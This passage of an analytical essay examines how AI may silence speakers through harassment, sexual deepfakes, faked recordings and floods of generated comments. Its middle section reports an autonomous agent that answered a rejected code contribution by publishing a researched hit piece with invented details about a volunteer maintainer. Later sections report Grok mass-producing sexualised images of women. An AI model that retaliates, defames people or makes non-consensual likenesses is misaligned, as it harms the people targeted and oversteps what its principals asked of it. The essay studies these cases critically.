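AI's ability to vary the messages probably matters more than the lower cost of producing them. If 200 messages share the same wording, the reporter can see that they come from one source, and a simple filter can remove them. If each has its own style, spelling and grievance, she may conclude that the whole town has turned against her. This would matter most to someone who withdraws because she feels unwelcome, since a person who withdraws because of a single credible death threat would probably have done so without the other 199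 messages.

AI can also make abuse more persistent. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, can look up a person's history, publish an attack on her and answer her replies at any hour. The attack may stay online and turn up whenever an employer searches for her name.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. In the UN Women survey, 24% of the women who answered said AI had played a part in online violence against them. The question included the words "to the best of your knowledge", and people often can't tell whether a machine wrote an insult. The category also ranges from sexual deepfakes to automated messages. The figures for each profession don't show a clear link between AI and self-censorship.

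| Women surveyed | Reported AI-assisted abuse | Self-censor on social media | Self-censor at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and other public communicators | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 28% | 43% | 20% |
| Journalists and media workers | 19% | 45% | 22% |

Activists reported AI-assisted abuse far more often than journalists did, but they reported slightly less self-censorship. The groups overlap, because a woman could select more than one profession, and they differ in many other ways. AI may still be driving women out, but a useful test would have to compare women who suffered AI-assisted abuse with women who suffered similar abuse without AI.

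Threat reports from AI companies give examples of abuse but don't show whether it drove its targets out of public discussion. In June 2025, OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write social media comments, including some attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. A company can count the accounts it bans and look for their posts, but it can't easily find out whether the person they attacked wrote less afterwards.

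### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The best documented case of an AI agent attacking someone by name began in February 2026 with a routine refusal. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python tool for drawing charts. The maintainers had been receiving so much poor AI-written code that they required any new code to come from a human who could show they understood it. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the software slightly faster, and Shambaugh closed the request.

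The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time. According to Shambaugh's first post about the attack, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent searched his past work and personal information to build a case that he was a hypocrite. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts.

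Shambaugh later obtained a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. In his third post, he reported that the agent had been active for 59 continuous hours and had published the attack about eight hours in. The agent's owner then came forward anonymously, claiming to have told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The owner denied telling it to attack anyone or reading the post before it appeared. Under its written instructions, the agent was to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down". In his fourth post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent.

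The attack did some damage to his reputation. In his second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account of events. The technology site Ars Technica then published a story that attributed to him quotations an AI tool had invented. It later withdrew the story and apologised.

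But the agent didn't silence Shambaugh. He spent hours that day writing a public reply, followed it with three more posts, and gave interviews. A month later, he told Jim Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he was "more excited" about volunteering than before and had never been afraid. The agent later posted an apology, and its account eventually became inactive after Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down.

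Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared, and the details support him. He recognised the author as software, so he didn't picture an angry stranger coming to his house. He had already removed his personal information from the companies that sell it, and he had the time and knowledge to investigate. A new volunteer without these advantages might have left the project after reading the same post. A reader commenting on Shambaugh's fourth post said she had deleted a social media page after a stalker used 300 bots to send her insults that included her personal information. Nobody seems to have checked her story, but it is closer than his to what people reported in the surveys.

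The case therefore shows that an agent can produce a researched personal attack, possibly without anyone asking for one, but not that such attacks work. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. This is a prediction, but a plausible one given how little effort the attack on him took.

### People who only watch

Harassment may silence people who only witness it. A resident who sees the reporter being harassed may decide not to write to the council about the flats. A survey of targets would miss her because she has received no messages, and no company could identify her from its records.

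The British survey gives the best indication of how common this might be. Stevens and colleagues asked people who had some fear of online harms where that fear came from. Among women, 65% named the media, 37% a female friend's experience and 35% a public figure's, compared with 30% who named their own. Men also named the media most often. 59% of the women and 41% of the men said these fears made them less likely to share opinions.

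Women were more afraid than men of every harm the survey asked about, although men reported more direct experience of trolling, hate speech and threats of physical violence. Fear therefore doesn't depend only on personal experience. Only 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with 40% of men. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that seeing abuse makes people quieter. People who already dislike public argument may also be more afraid of abuse.

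A 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors, cited by Smirnov and colleagues, asked about this more directly. Of those who had witnessed harassment, 20% said they had stopped contributing for a while, and another 5% said they had stopped altogether. The editors chose whether to take part, and those who had left for good were presumably hard to reach.

Evidence from video games, by contrast, suggests that people who see abuse don't always go silent. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* found that 82% of the adolescent players surveyed had witnessed harassment based on hatred of a group. Those who had seen more of it were no more likely to withdraw when they met hate speech. They were somewhat more likely to report it or confront the speaker, and more likely to be abusive in return. These correlations were weak, and players who hated the atmosphere may have quit before the survey.

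Research on surveillance gives some reason to think that people can be deterred by things that haven't happened to them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Most of the people who stopped reading had presumably never been in trouble for what they read, and seem to have stopped because they had learnt what might happen. Penney's study concerns governments and reading, though, and people may respond differently to insults from strangers.

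### What a ban based on distress would miss

A harassment ban meant to prevent distress already covers most of the abuse in these studies. It would stop an assistant from writing the 200 hostile messages, without anyone having to prove that the reporter would have stopped writing. If the ban works, it also protects the residents who would have seen the abuse. A company can therefore refuse the most obvious requests without considering whether they would silence anyone.

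The ban is less useful when the target is hard to upset. Shambaugh said the attack didn't bother him personally, and that he worried more about readers who would believe it. He first called the post defamatory, but he told Weiss he didn't consider it libellous, because the false parts did him no serious harm. A reviewer who asked only how much the post distressed him would find little wrong with it. A rule against misleading claims about real people would work better because it would address the damage to his reputation.

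The largest gap is the effect on bystanders. Suppose the resident can send the reporter 200 private emails or post 200 public replies under her articles. The emails might distress her just as much, but only the replies would show other people what they could face if they wrote about the flats. A company concerned only with distress would have no reason to treat the replies as worse. If it also cared about deterrence, it would consider who was likely to see the abuse, and it might refuse to help with a public campaign against even someone as thick-skinned as Shambaugh because other volunteers would see it.

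Such a rule would have to apply only to attacks, not to everything that frightens people. In the British survey, the most common source of fear was the media, which includes honest reporting about abuse. The reporter's article about the 200 messages might scare more residents than the messages did, and an assistant that refused to help her write it for that reason would be silencing her.

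## Do sexual deepfakes and faked likenesses silence the people they depict?

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or audio clip of a real person doing or saying something they never did. Sexual deepfakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. They plainly harm the people they depict, most of whom are women. It is less clear that they silence those women, because researchers have mostly counted images and websites rather than studied what the women did afterwards.

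Sexual deepfakes are one kind of targeted synthetic media, which is any AI-made material that depicts or imitates a particular person. Non-sexual examples include a comic video of the mayor and the faked recording of the small-town reporter offering a councillor favourable coverage.

### Politicians on deepfake sites

In July 2026, the Berlin think tank Agora Digital Transformation searched deepfake sites for the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments from all 27 EU countries. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reports that the search found deepfake pornography linked to 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women searched and one in 500 of the men.

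The researchers chose 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs of women in public life, and used Google's search tools to look for each name on them. As a check, they also searched for 100 invented names. Seven produced results, all because real adult performers had those names. A politician could also share a performer's name, and seven in a hundred is about the rate Shultz found among women, so the accuracy of the count depends on how well the researchers removed such matches. Pages that carry a member's portrait or biography are less likely to be mistaken matches.

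Shultz found that women in parliament had 33 times men's odds of appearing, after adjusting for age, party, seniority, migration background guessed from names, and national deepfake laws. Because appearances are rare, this means women were roughly 33 times as likely to appear. Women who led parties or served as ministers appeared more often than other women.

Agora's phrase is "depicted in or associated with", and "associated with" is broad. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the researchers found actual fake images or videos in 38 cases. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search records that no longer led to anything. If each of the 38 cases was a different member, at least 37 were women, or about one woman in 50.

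*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a September follow-up, covered the 720 members of the European Parliament and 200 websites. It linked 46 women, about one in six of the parliament's women, and four men to deepfake pornography. The breakdown by type of link lists some members in several rows.

| What the search found under a member's name | Members |
|---|---|
| A live sexual fake | 8 |
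| A page with a biography or portrait beside a link to an AI undressing tool | 22 |
| An active page under the member's name, source photographs, or a forum request for images | 11 |
| A search record that no longer leads to any content | 37 |
| A search record from a site that has since gone, for instance after a seizure | 26 |

All eight members with live fakes were women. The researchers call pages with undressing tools "gateways" because a visitor can go from an official portrait to a sexual fake in a few clicks. Some of the dead records may never have led to an image, since websites also use politicians' names to attract search traffic.

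Both audits measured members' exposure to deepfakes but not whether it led them to withdraw. The audits covered only people still in office, so they couldn't have found a member who had resigned over a deepfake. Some members may not have known that they were on these sites. An image can't deter a woman who has never heard of it, though it can still damage her standing with people who have seen it.

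### Evidence that people withdraw

Officials often describe silencing as the purpose of such attacks, but that doesn't show that the attacks succeed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), for example, says that women in public roles face more sexualised attacks, which aim to undermine their credibility and deter them from taking part.

Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. In that research, 22% of the women in politics who had suffered digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. But digital violence includes much besides deepfakes, and many people who consider leaving a job stay in it.

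Individual accounts bear more directly on whether fakes silence people, but they differ. Gráinne Seoige, an Irish broadcaster, was standing for parliament in 2024 when a fake pornographic image of her spread on WhatsApp. She tried to suppress what had happened and carry on campaigning, according to *Women politics and AI*, a post by Elect Her, a British group that helps women stand for office. After two years of recovery, she now campaigns for better protection.

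After a fake pornographic video of her spread in 2018, the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote in HuffPost that she had once been very opinionated but now censored herself online. Her attackers had also published her phone number and forged tweets in her name, so the video may not have been the only cause. She continued to work as a journalist.

The public knows about these women because they chose to speak. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, also spoke out, telling a news agency that people had digitally undressed her and her colleagues against their will. A woman who quietly closed her account or decided not to run for office would have good reason not to say why, so stories like these can't establish how common withdrawal is.

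Agora could repeat its audit after the next elections and check whether members with fakes online run again as often as similar women without them. It would have to allow for seniority, because ministers and party leaders appear on the sites more often and probably have stronger reasons to stay in politics.

### Nine days of Grok images

The largest known burst of sexualised fakes came from Grok, an ordinary chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. According to Lawfare, the woman received each picture as a notification.

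Interest in Grok's image generator surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson of the New York Times report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

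The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a higher total of three million sexualised images made by Grok in 11 days. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images, about 65% of which it judged sexualised. The estimate included images of men and children as well as women, and any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear counted as sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 overall.

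Both figures count images regardless of consent, although Shultz describes the three million as non-consensual. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or requests, or determined who had consented. Some people had presumably asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk did. Even if half the images of women were requested this way, Grok would still have made about 900,000 without consent in nine days.

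X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, the company said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

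Regulators reacted quickly but have finished little. Malaysia banned Grok for a time. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had reached no finding by then. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for generating sexual deepfakes because the law doesn't cover images a chatbot makes in a private exchange.

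The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which mentioned Grok.

The public setting makes deterrence plausible. A woman who posted a holiday photograph on X that week risked someone replying with a sexualised version, visible to the people she had posted it for. Other women who saw this happen could keep their own photographs off the site, but the counts don't show how many did. X's head of product said that early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Many women could still have left, since the people making the images were also using the site.

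### Being forced to deny it

On 5 January, one woman responded to a sexualised image of herself with "Immediately delete this" and said she hadn't given permission. The image didn't stop her from speaking, but she should never have had to say this.

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen argue that a deepfake can force its target to say things she would rather not say, because she has to deny or correct what it appears to show. They call this illocutionary wronging.

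The faked audio clip puts pressure on the reporter because people trust recordings. Her readers seem to have heard her ask for favours, which is stronger evidence than a rumour. Some of them will take silence as an admission, but if she denies it, more people will hear about the clip and she will spend her next column defending her honesty instead of writing about the flats. A sexual fake can leave her with a worse choice, since she may have to discuss her own body in public to explain why the picture isn't real.

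Illocutionary disablement prevents a speaker from performing a speech act she wants to perform. The reporter has nearly the reverse problem, because she has to issue a denial she doesn't want to make. Both lose some control over what they do with words. A forced denial can lead to silencing if it takes time and attention away from her reporting, though it isn't silencing in itself.

Any false accusation puts some pressure on its target to reply, so deepfakes differ from older smears only in degree. The size of the difference depends on how much people trust recordings. As the public learns how easy they are to fake, the reporter may be able to ignore a clip without seeming guilty, but the same distrust hurts people whose recordings are real.

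### When a real recording passes for a fake

Suppose the reporter records the developer offering her money and posts the recording online. He says it is an obvious AI fake. Readers who have heard other fakes may reasonably doubt her, even though the recording is real.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers similarly wouldn't confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's cars were genuine, arguing that he was often a subject of deepfakes. In 2023, the judge called the argument deeply troubling and refused to let Musk avoid questions that way.

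Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learnt about a real political scandal, then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial increased support for him when people had only read about the scandal, but made little difference when they had seen video of it. They ran the experiments before convincing AI video was easy to make, so video may protect an accuser less in 2026.

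The liar's dividend gives a company a reason to refuse realistic forgeries beyond protecting the person depicted. Every forgery that fools the public makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. This harms people who have such evidence, such as a tenant who has filmed his landlord threatening him. They may have no connection with the original fake, and the depicted person's consent to it wouldn't protect them.

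### How the five ways apply

A sexual fake, a faked statement and a labelled piece of satire can all use the same photograph of the reporter, but they differ in how they threaten her ability to speak.

| Way of silencing | Sexual deepfake | Faked statement | Labelled satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | She may post less, and other women may take it as a warning | She may avoid subjects that attract forgers | Usually no worse than ordinary mockery |
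| Illocutionary disablement | Some people may treat whatever she posts as sexual material | Her true denial may pass for another fake | Many joke denials may lead readers to mistake a real one |
| Discrediting | Some people may think less of her word even if they know the image is fake | Readers may believe the forgery and therefore disbelieve her | Little, unless someone removes the label |
| Crowding out | Fakes may fill the search results for her name | Talk about the forgery may displace her own subject | Rare |
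| Removal | An employer may drop her to avoid embarrassment | An editor may suspend her for words she never said | Rare |

A label helps much more with a faked statement than with a sexual image. Once listeners know that an audio clip is fake, it gives them no reason to think the reporter takes bribes. But when Grok undressed a woman in a picture on X, everyone watching could see that a machine had made the picture, and it still humiliated her. Sexual deepfakes can therefore deter women from speaking without deceiving anyone, and a rule that allows any labeled fake would miss most of the problem.

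There is some evidence that sexual deepfakes drive out the people they depict. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) cites earlier research in which private individuals suffered at work and in job searches after someone manipulated their likeness in a sexual context. The claim that deepfakes crowd out other material about a person is more speculative. Agora searched the deepfake sites, so its results don't show what would rank at the top of an ordinary search for a politician's name.

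### What silencing adds to consent

We can condemn sexual deepfakes without showing that they silence anyone. If a stranger makes a sexual image of the reporter, he has used her body without asking her and exposed her to contempt. That is wrong even if she never finds out. OpenAI and Anthropic already have rules against such images on grounds like these.

Bariach and colleagues observe that most harms from a faked likeness come from distributing it, because the person who made it knows it is fake. If the stranger keeps the image on his phone, the risk of silencing her gives almost no reason to object, but consent and dignity still do. Making silencing a requirement would also be unfair to victims, because it would protect a woman like Seoige, who tried to keep campaigning, less than one who gave up.

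Silencing can still affect how seriously a company treats a case and how fast it acts. A sexual fake of a candidate that spreads a week before an election may do lasting damage to voters as well as to her, since they may lose a candidate they wanted. Her consent and dignity would matter just as much a month after the vote, but a quick response would no longer help keep her in the race.

The difference between objecting to a likeness for lack of consent and objecting because it silences someone is clearer with satire of powerful people. Suppose a resident wants a comic video of the mayor wearing a crown and driving a digger through the bus depot. A strict consent rule would forbid it because the mayor hasn't agreed to it. But the video is unlikely to silence him, and a refusal would deprive the resident of a traditional way to criticise someone in office.

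Courts have distinguished ridicule from imitation. Bariach and colleagues describe a case in which an Israeli coffee company's advertisement used an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of its rival Nespresso. Israel's Supreme Court held that the company meant to ridicule Nespresso, not to imitate Clooney, and that no reasonable viewer would see a likeness.

Extending the same freedom to sexual images just because their target is powerful would be a mistake. A prime minister can make herself heard in many ways, so a company that considered only whether an image would silence her might allow it. Yet Agora found that women in senior positions were the most exposed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* lists Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and the former US vice-president Kamala Harris among the people in the Grok pictures. A policy based on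 consent and dignity protects such women better than one based on silencing.

Silencing explains more of what is wrong with non-sexual deepfakes than with sexual ones. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, examined 82 deepfakes of prominent public figures and found that 25.6% invented statements to mislead the public, while 10.9% were sexual. A fake in which the reporter calmly announces that she is leaving journalism exposes nothing private and isn't degrading. It would break a rule on consent or honesty, but neither rule explains why it is worse than a fake in which she recommends a brand of tea. It is worse because it could lead her readers to stop paying attention to her work.

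Women who withdraw without appearing in a fake are a separate case, because nobody has violated their consent or privacy. Rochel quotes an open letter in which 119 members of the European Parliament warned that any young woman considering a political career must now reckon with the possibility of being faked. The headline of Martínez Collado (2026), *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa*, quotes a similar description of these images as a way to discipline all women.

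As with bystanders to harassment, a company has reason to count these women only if it weighs silencing. But neither the letter nor the headline measures how many women decided against politics, and Shultz's figure of one woman in 14 may itself alarm readers who don't notice how many of those cases involved no surviving image. A company can still refuse to make the images without knowing how large the risk is, because refusing doesn't stop anyone from reporting such figures.

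### The laws, and the tools beyond their reach

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made fake that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real picture. When the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act gives psychological, financial and reputational harm as examples and doesn't mention lost speech. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

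The EU has also targeted the companies that supply the tools. Its ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, companies may not sell AI systems for making such images, or sell systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and people may not use a system for that purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026).

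The case for the ban rested mainly on consent and dignity. The European Parliament's March position defined the images by the depicted person's lack of consent. In the Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the law, said the apps' purpose was "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy* (Henkemeier and Goodger, 2026) describes Denmark's broader law as protecting a person's voice and appearance as intellectual property, which could cover the faked recording of the reporter. When it proposed the law, the Danish government said parody and satire would remain legal.

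Agora did not find lower exposure in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes. Shultz takes this as a sign of poor enforcement, but there are other explanations. Italy's law dates only from October 2025. A website hosted abroad can show a deepfake of an Italian politician to anyone, and the person who made it may live in a third country. Governments may also pass these laws because their politicians have already been targeted, which would make the laws look ineffective even if they helped.

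Shortly before Agora published its first audit, the Manhattan District Attorney's office seized eight sites, which ended the exposure of 19 of the 147 members. But more than a month after the authorities shut another site, CFake, Agora could still find 47 records from it through Google.

No assistant's policy can stop a person from running an image model on his own computer. Shultz cites research by the group AI Forensics, which found that the most-used image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, complied at once with requests to undress people. Agora found one downloadable model there built to reproduce a particular politician's likeness. Someone determined to attack the reporter could use such a tool after ChatGPT or Claude refused.

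But most people who made these images on X probably weren't that determined. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, after years of effort by people who had sought the site out. Grok produced about forty times as many sexualised images of women in nine days, when users only had to type a reply. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than an image. But output also dropped as soon as X began charging for the feature.

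## Can machine-made volume crowd out other speakers?

Crowding out is harder to spot than the harm in the undressed photographs Grok made, which was visible in each image. Every message in a flood can be polite, lawful and even true, and the damage depends on how many arrive and how much time their readers have. A company that judges its assistant's outputs one at a time could therefore approve all of them and still help crowd out other speakers. There is good evidence that public bodies receive huge numbers of fabricated messages, but much less evidence that anyone went unheard as a result.

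### When attention runs short

In "Is the First Amendment Obsolete?", a 2017 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the law professor Tim Wu argued that American free speech law assumes conditions that no longer exist. Judges shaped it in the 1920s, when few people could publish, listeners seemed to have time for those who did, and the main danger was a government that jailed speakers. Publishing is now cheap, and speakers compete for an audience. Wu took this idea from Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

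If attention is scarce, someone can control speech by using up listeners' time instead of acting against the speaker directly. Wu calls this flooding. It has an advantage over arresting a critic, because an arrest may make her famous.

Geoffrey Stone, another legal scholar, argued in a response for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the law is not obsolete. He thought the newer threats seem so important only because the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment has worked so well. Their dispute is about constitutional law, and Wu's point about attention applies to an AI company whoever is right.

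The best-documented flood of posts comes from China. A blogger released leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identifies 43,757 posts in those emails that were written for the government but presented as the opinions of ordinary people. It estimates that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year nationwide.

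These writers mostly cheered for China and its revolutionary history, in coordinated bursts. Almost none argued with the government's critics, although most observers had assumed they did. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to distract people from discussions and events that might lead to collective action. Unless a content policy bans hidden authorship, a cheerful post about a national hero is unlikely to break its rules.

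The national total is an extrapolation from one district, and the content and timing of posts can't show whether readers were distracted. The study also found that social media users were bad at recognising the posts. The people they accused of being government writers mostly taunted foreign countries or argued, and some were almost certainly innocent, including a comedian and a lawyer. People who know about a flood of posts may therefore start dismissing genuine speakers as part of it.

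### One genuine comment in a hundred

Suppose the bus depot consultation attracts 300 comments from residents, and someone adds 30,000 that an AI assistant wrote. An official has time to read 100 and picks them at random. Residents wrote just under 1% of the 30,300 comments, so he can expect to read about one of theirs, and there is a 37% chance that he will read none. To find 100 comments from residents, he would have to read about 10,100 in total, which would take more than eight working weeks at two minutes each.

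Software could help by removing generated comments before he starts. The table assumes that it never removes a genuine one.

| Generated comments removed | Generated comments left | Genuine comments in a random 100 | Chance that he reads a given resident's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | About 1 | 1 in 303 |
| 90% | 3,000 | About 9 | 1 in 33 |
| 99% | 300 | About 50 | 1 in 6 |
| No flood | 0 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

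Even software that catches 99% of the machine-made comments leaves each resident with half the chance she had before. Real software would also discard some genuine comments. If it discarded one in ten, 30 residents would lose their say without knowing it, probably including some who had used an assistant to tidy their English.

How much the council loses depends on what residents have to tell it. If most worry about traffic, the official can learn that from a handful of comments. But if only one resident, a retired bus driver, knows that fuel once leaked into the soil under the depot, the council has a 1 in 303 chance of learning this from the official's sample.

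### Fake comments in real proceedings

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported. According to The Republic's *NY AG*, a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old college student apparently produced another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

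Attorney General Letitia James said that masses of fake comments were drowning out Americans' voices. According to her account in WBFO (2021), marketing companies lured people to websites with freebies, then took their identities and made up their responses. *AG Report* (Today's General Counsel, 2021) adds that the investigation found no evidence that the internet providers had direct knowledge of the fraud, and that fake comments came from both sides. Fakes from opposite sides partly cancel out in a simple tally, but someone looking for genuine comments has to sort through all of them.

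This happened five years before ChatGPT, so a flood doesn't require an AI assistant. It is uncertain how much difference the fakes made, because about four million comments were genuine, far more than officials could have read closely, and the commission's chairman already favoured repeal.

AI played some part in a more recent case, but nobody has established how much. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's main air pollution authority voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board's agenda items usually attract a handful of comments at most, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy.

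Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the authority contacted roughly 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they hadn't sent anything. Five replies are too few to show how many emails were forged. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people, and 20,000 responses would be only 4% of them.

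The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* therefore goes further than the evidence supports. The story mentions other pressures on the board, including a federal prosecutor's threat of legal action. It also doesn't describe any supporter whose letter went unread. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and some spoke for the plan. If the emails did damage, they probably did so by making opposition look larger than it was, not by hiding the other side's arguments.

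### What the swarm paper observes and what it forecasts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect fake crowds to become much more convincing (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Current detectors look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but agents in a swarm could each have their own slang, opinions and posting hours.

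Some of what the paper describes has already happened. It reports deepfakes in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It also describes the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into AI companies' training data.

The researchers describe their claims about crowding out as conditional forecasts. They think easily produced AI posts could fill social media feeds until people have trouble finding human conversation. Users and ranking software might then rely on follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and politicians. Ordinary people would lose their audience without anyone targeting them, partly because of the defences against AI posts.

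The paper also gives a reason for doubt. During Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. That is plausible, but more posts don't guarantee more readers on a social network, where software ranks posts and most go unseen. A swarm would have to win attention or fake it, for example by liking its own posts. It is easier to flood a council that has promised to consider every letter than a social network.

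### Reports that get a speaker suspended

Volume can also remove a speaker altogether. Social networks ask users to report posts that break the rules, but they receive more reports than their moderators can examine carefully. If 500 accounts accuse the small-town reporter of harassment in one evening, software may suspend her, or a hurried moderator may treat the number of complaints as evidence. Her attackers can use the network's protection against abuse to silence her without answering anything she wrote.

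In 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it had removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false complaints against individual critics of the government. The network didn't need an AI assistant to do this, but an assistant could make such a campaign harder to catch by inventing a different incident for each report. False reports may also delay help for people in the same queue with real complaints, such as death threats.

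The swarm paper mentions false reporting only as a risk. It proposes tools that would let users label and hide posts from likely swarms, and warns that a swarm could turn those tools against legitimate opponents. A defence against abuse would then hide a legitimate speaker's posts, much as false reports can get a speaker suspended.

### Real people who write more

The companies' bans on fake personas and false accusations cover most of these cases, but not those in which real people use an assistant to write more under their own names.

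arXiv, a free online repository where scientists post papers before peer review, has this problem. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figures: 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough, so a surge needn't involve any deception. But volunteers check the papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. This is better evidence of crowding out than either set of fake comments provides, although a delayed paper does eventually appear.

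Since 1 October, arXiv has barred anyone from submitting more than two papers in a calendar month or having more than three under consideration. The limit applies to careful authors as well as careless ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards it, and that arXiv is now fitting the pace of science to its volunteers' spare time. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting, while a prolific researcher who works alone has no way around it.

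The alternatives to a monthly limit can be harsher on people with little to submit. In January, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. Cohen (2026) reports that SocArXiv, a similar repository for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators. Someone with one good paper about AI had to go elsewhere, but a monthly limit like arXiv's wouldn't have affected her.

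### Who gains from easier writing, and who should limit it

Honest machine-made volume also includes submissions from people who couldn't take part before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, notes that AI may especially help people with disabilities to write comments and prepare testimony. It also describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object and drafts the letters. The couple who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours working through the planning system to oppose one building conversion, work that a developer can pay a consultant to do.

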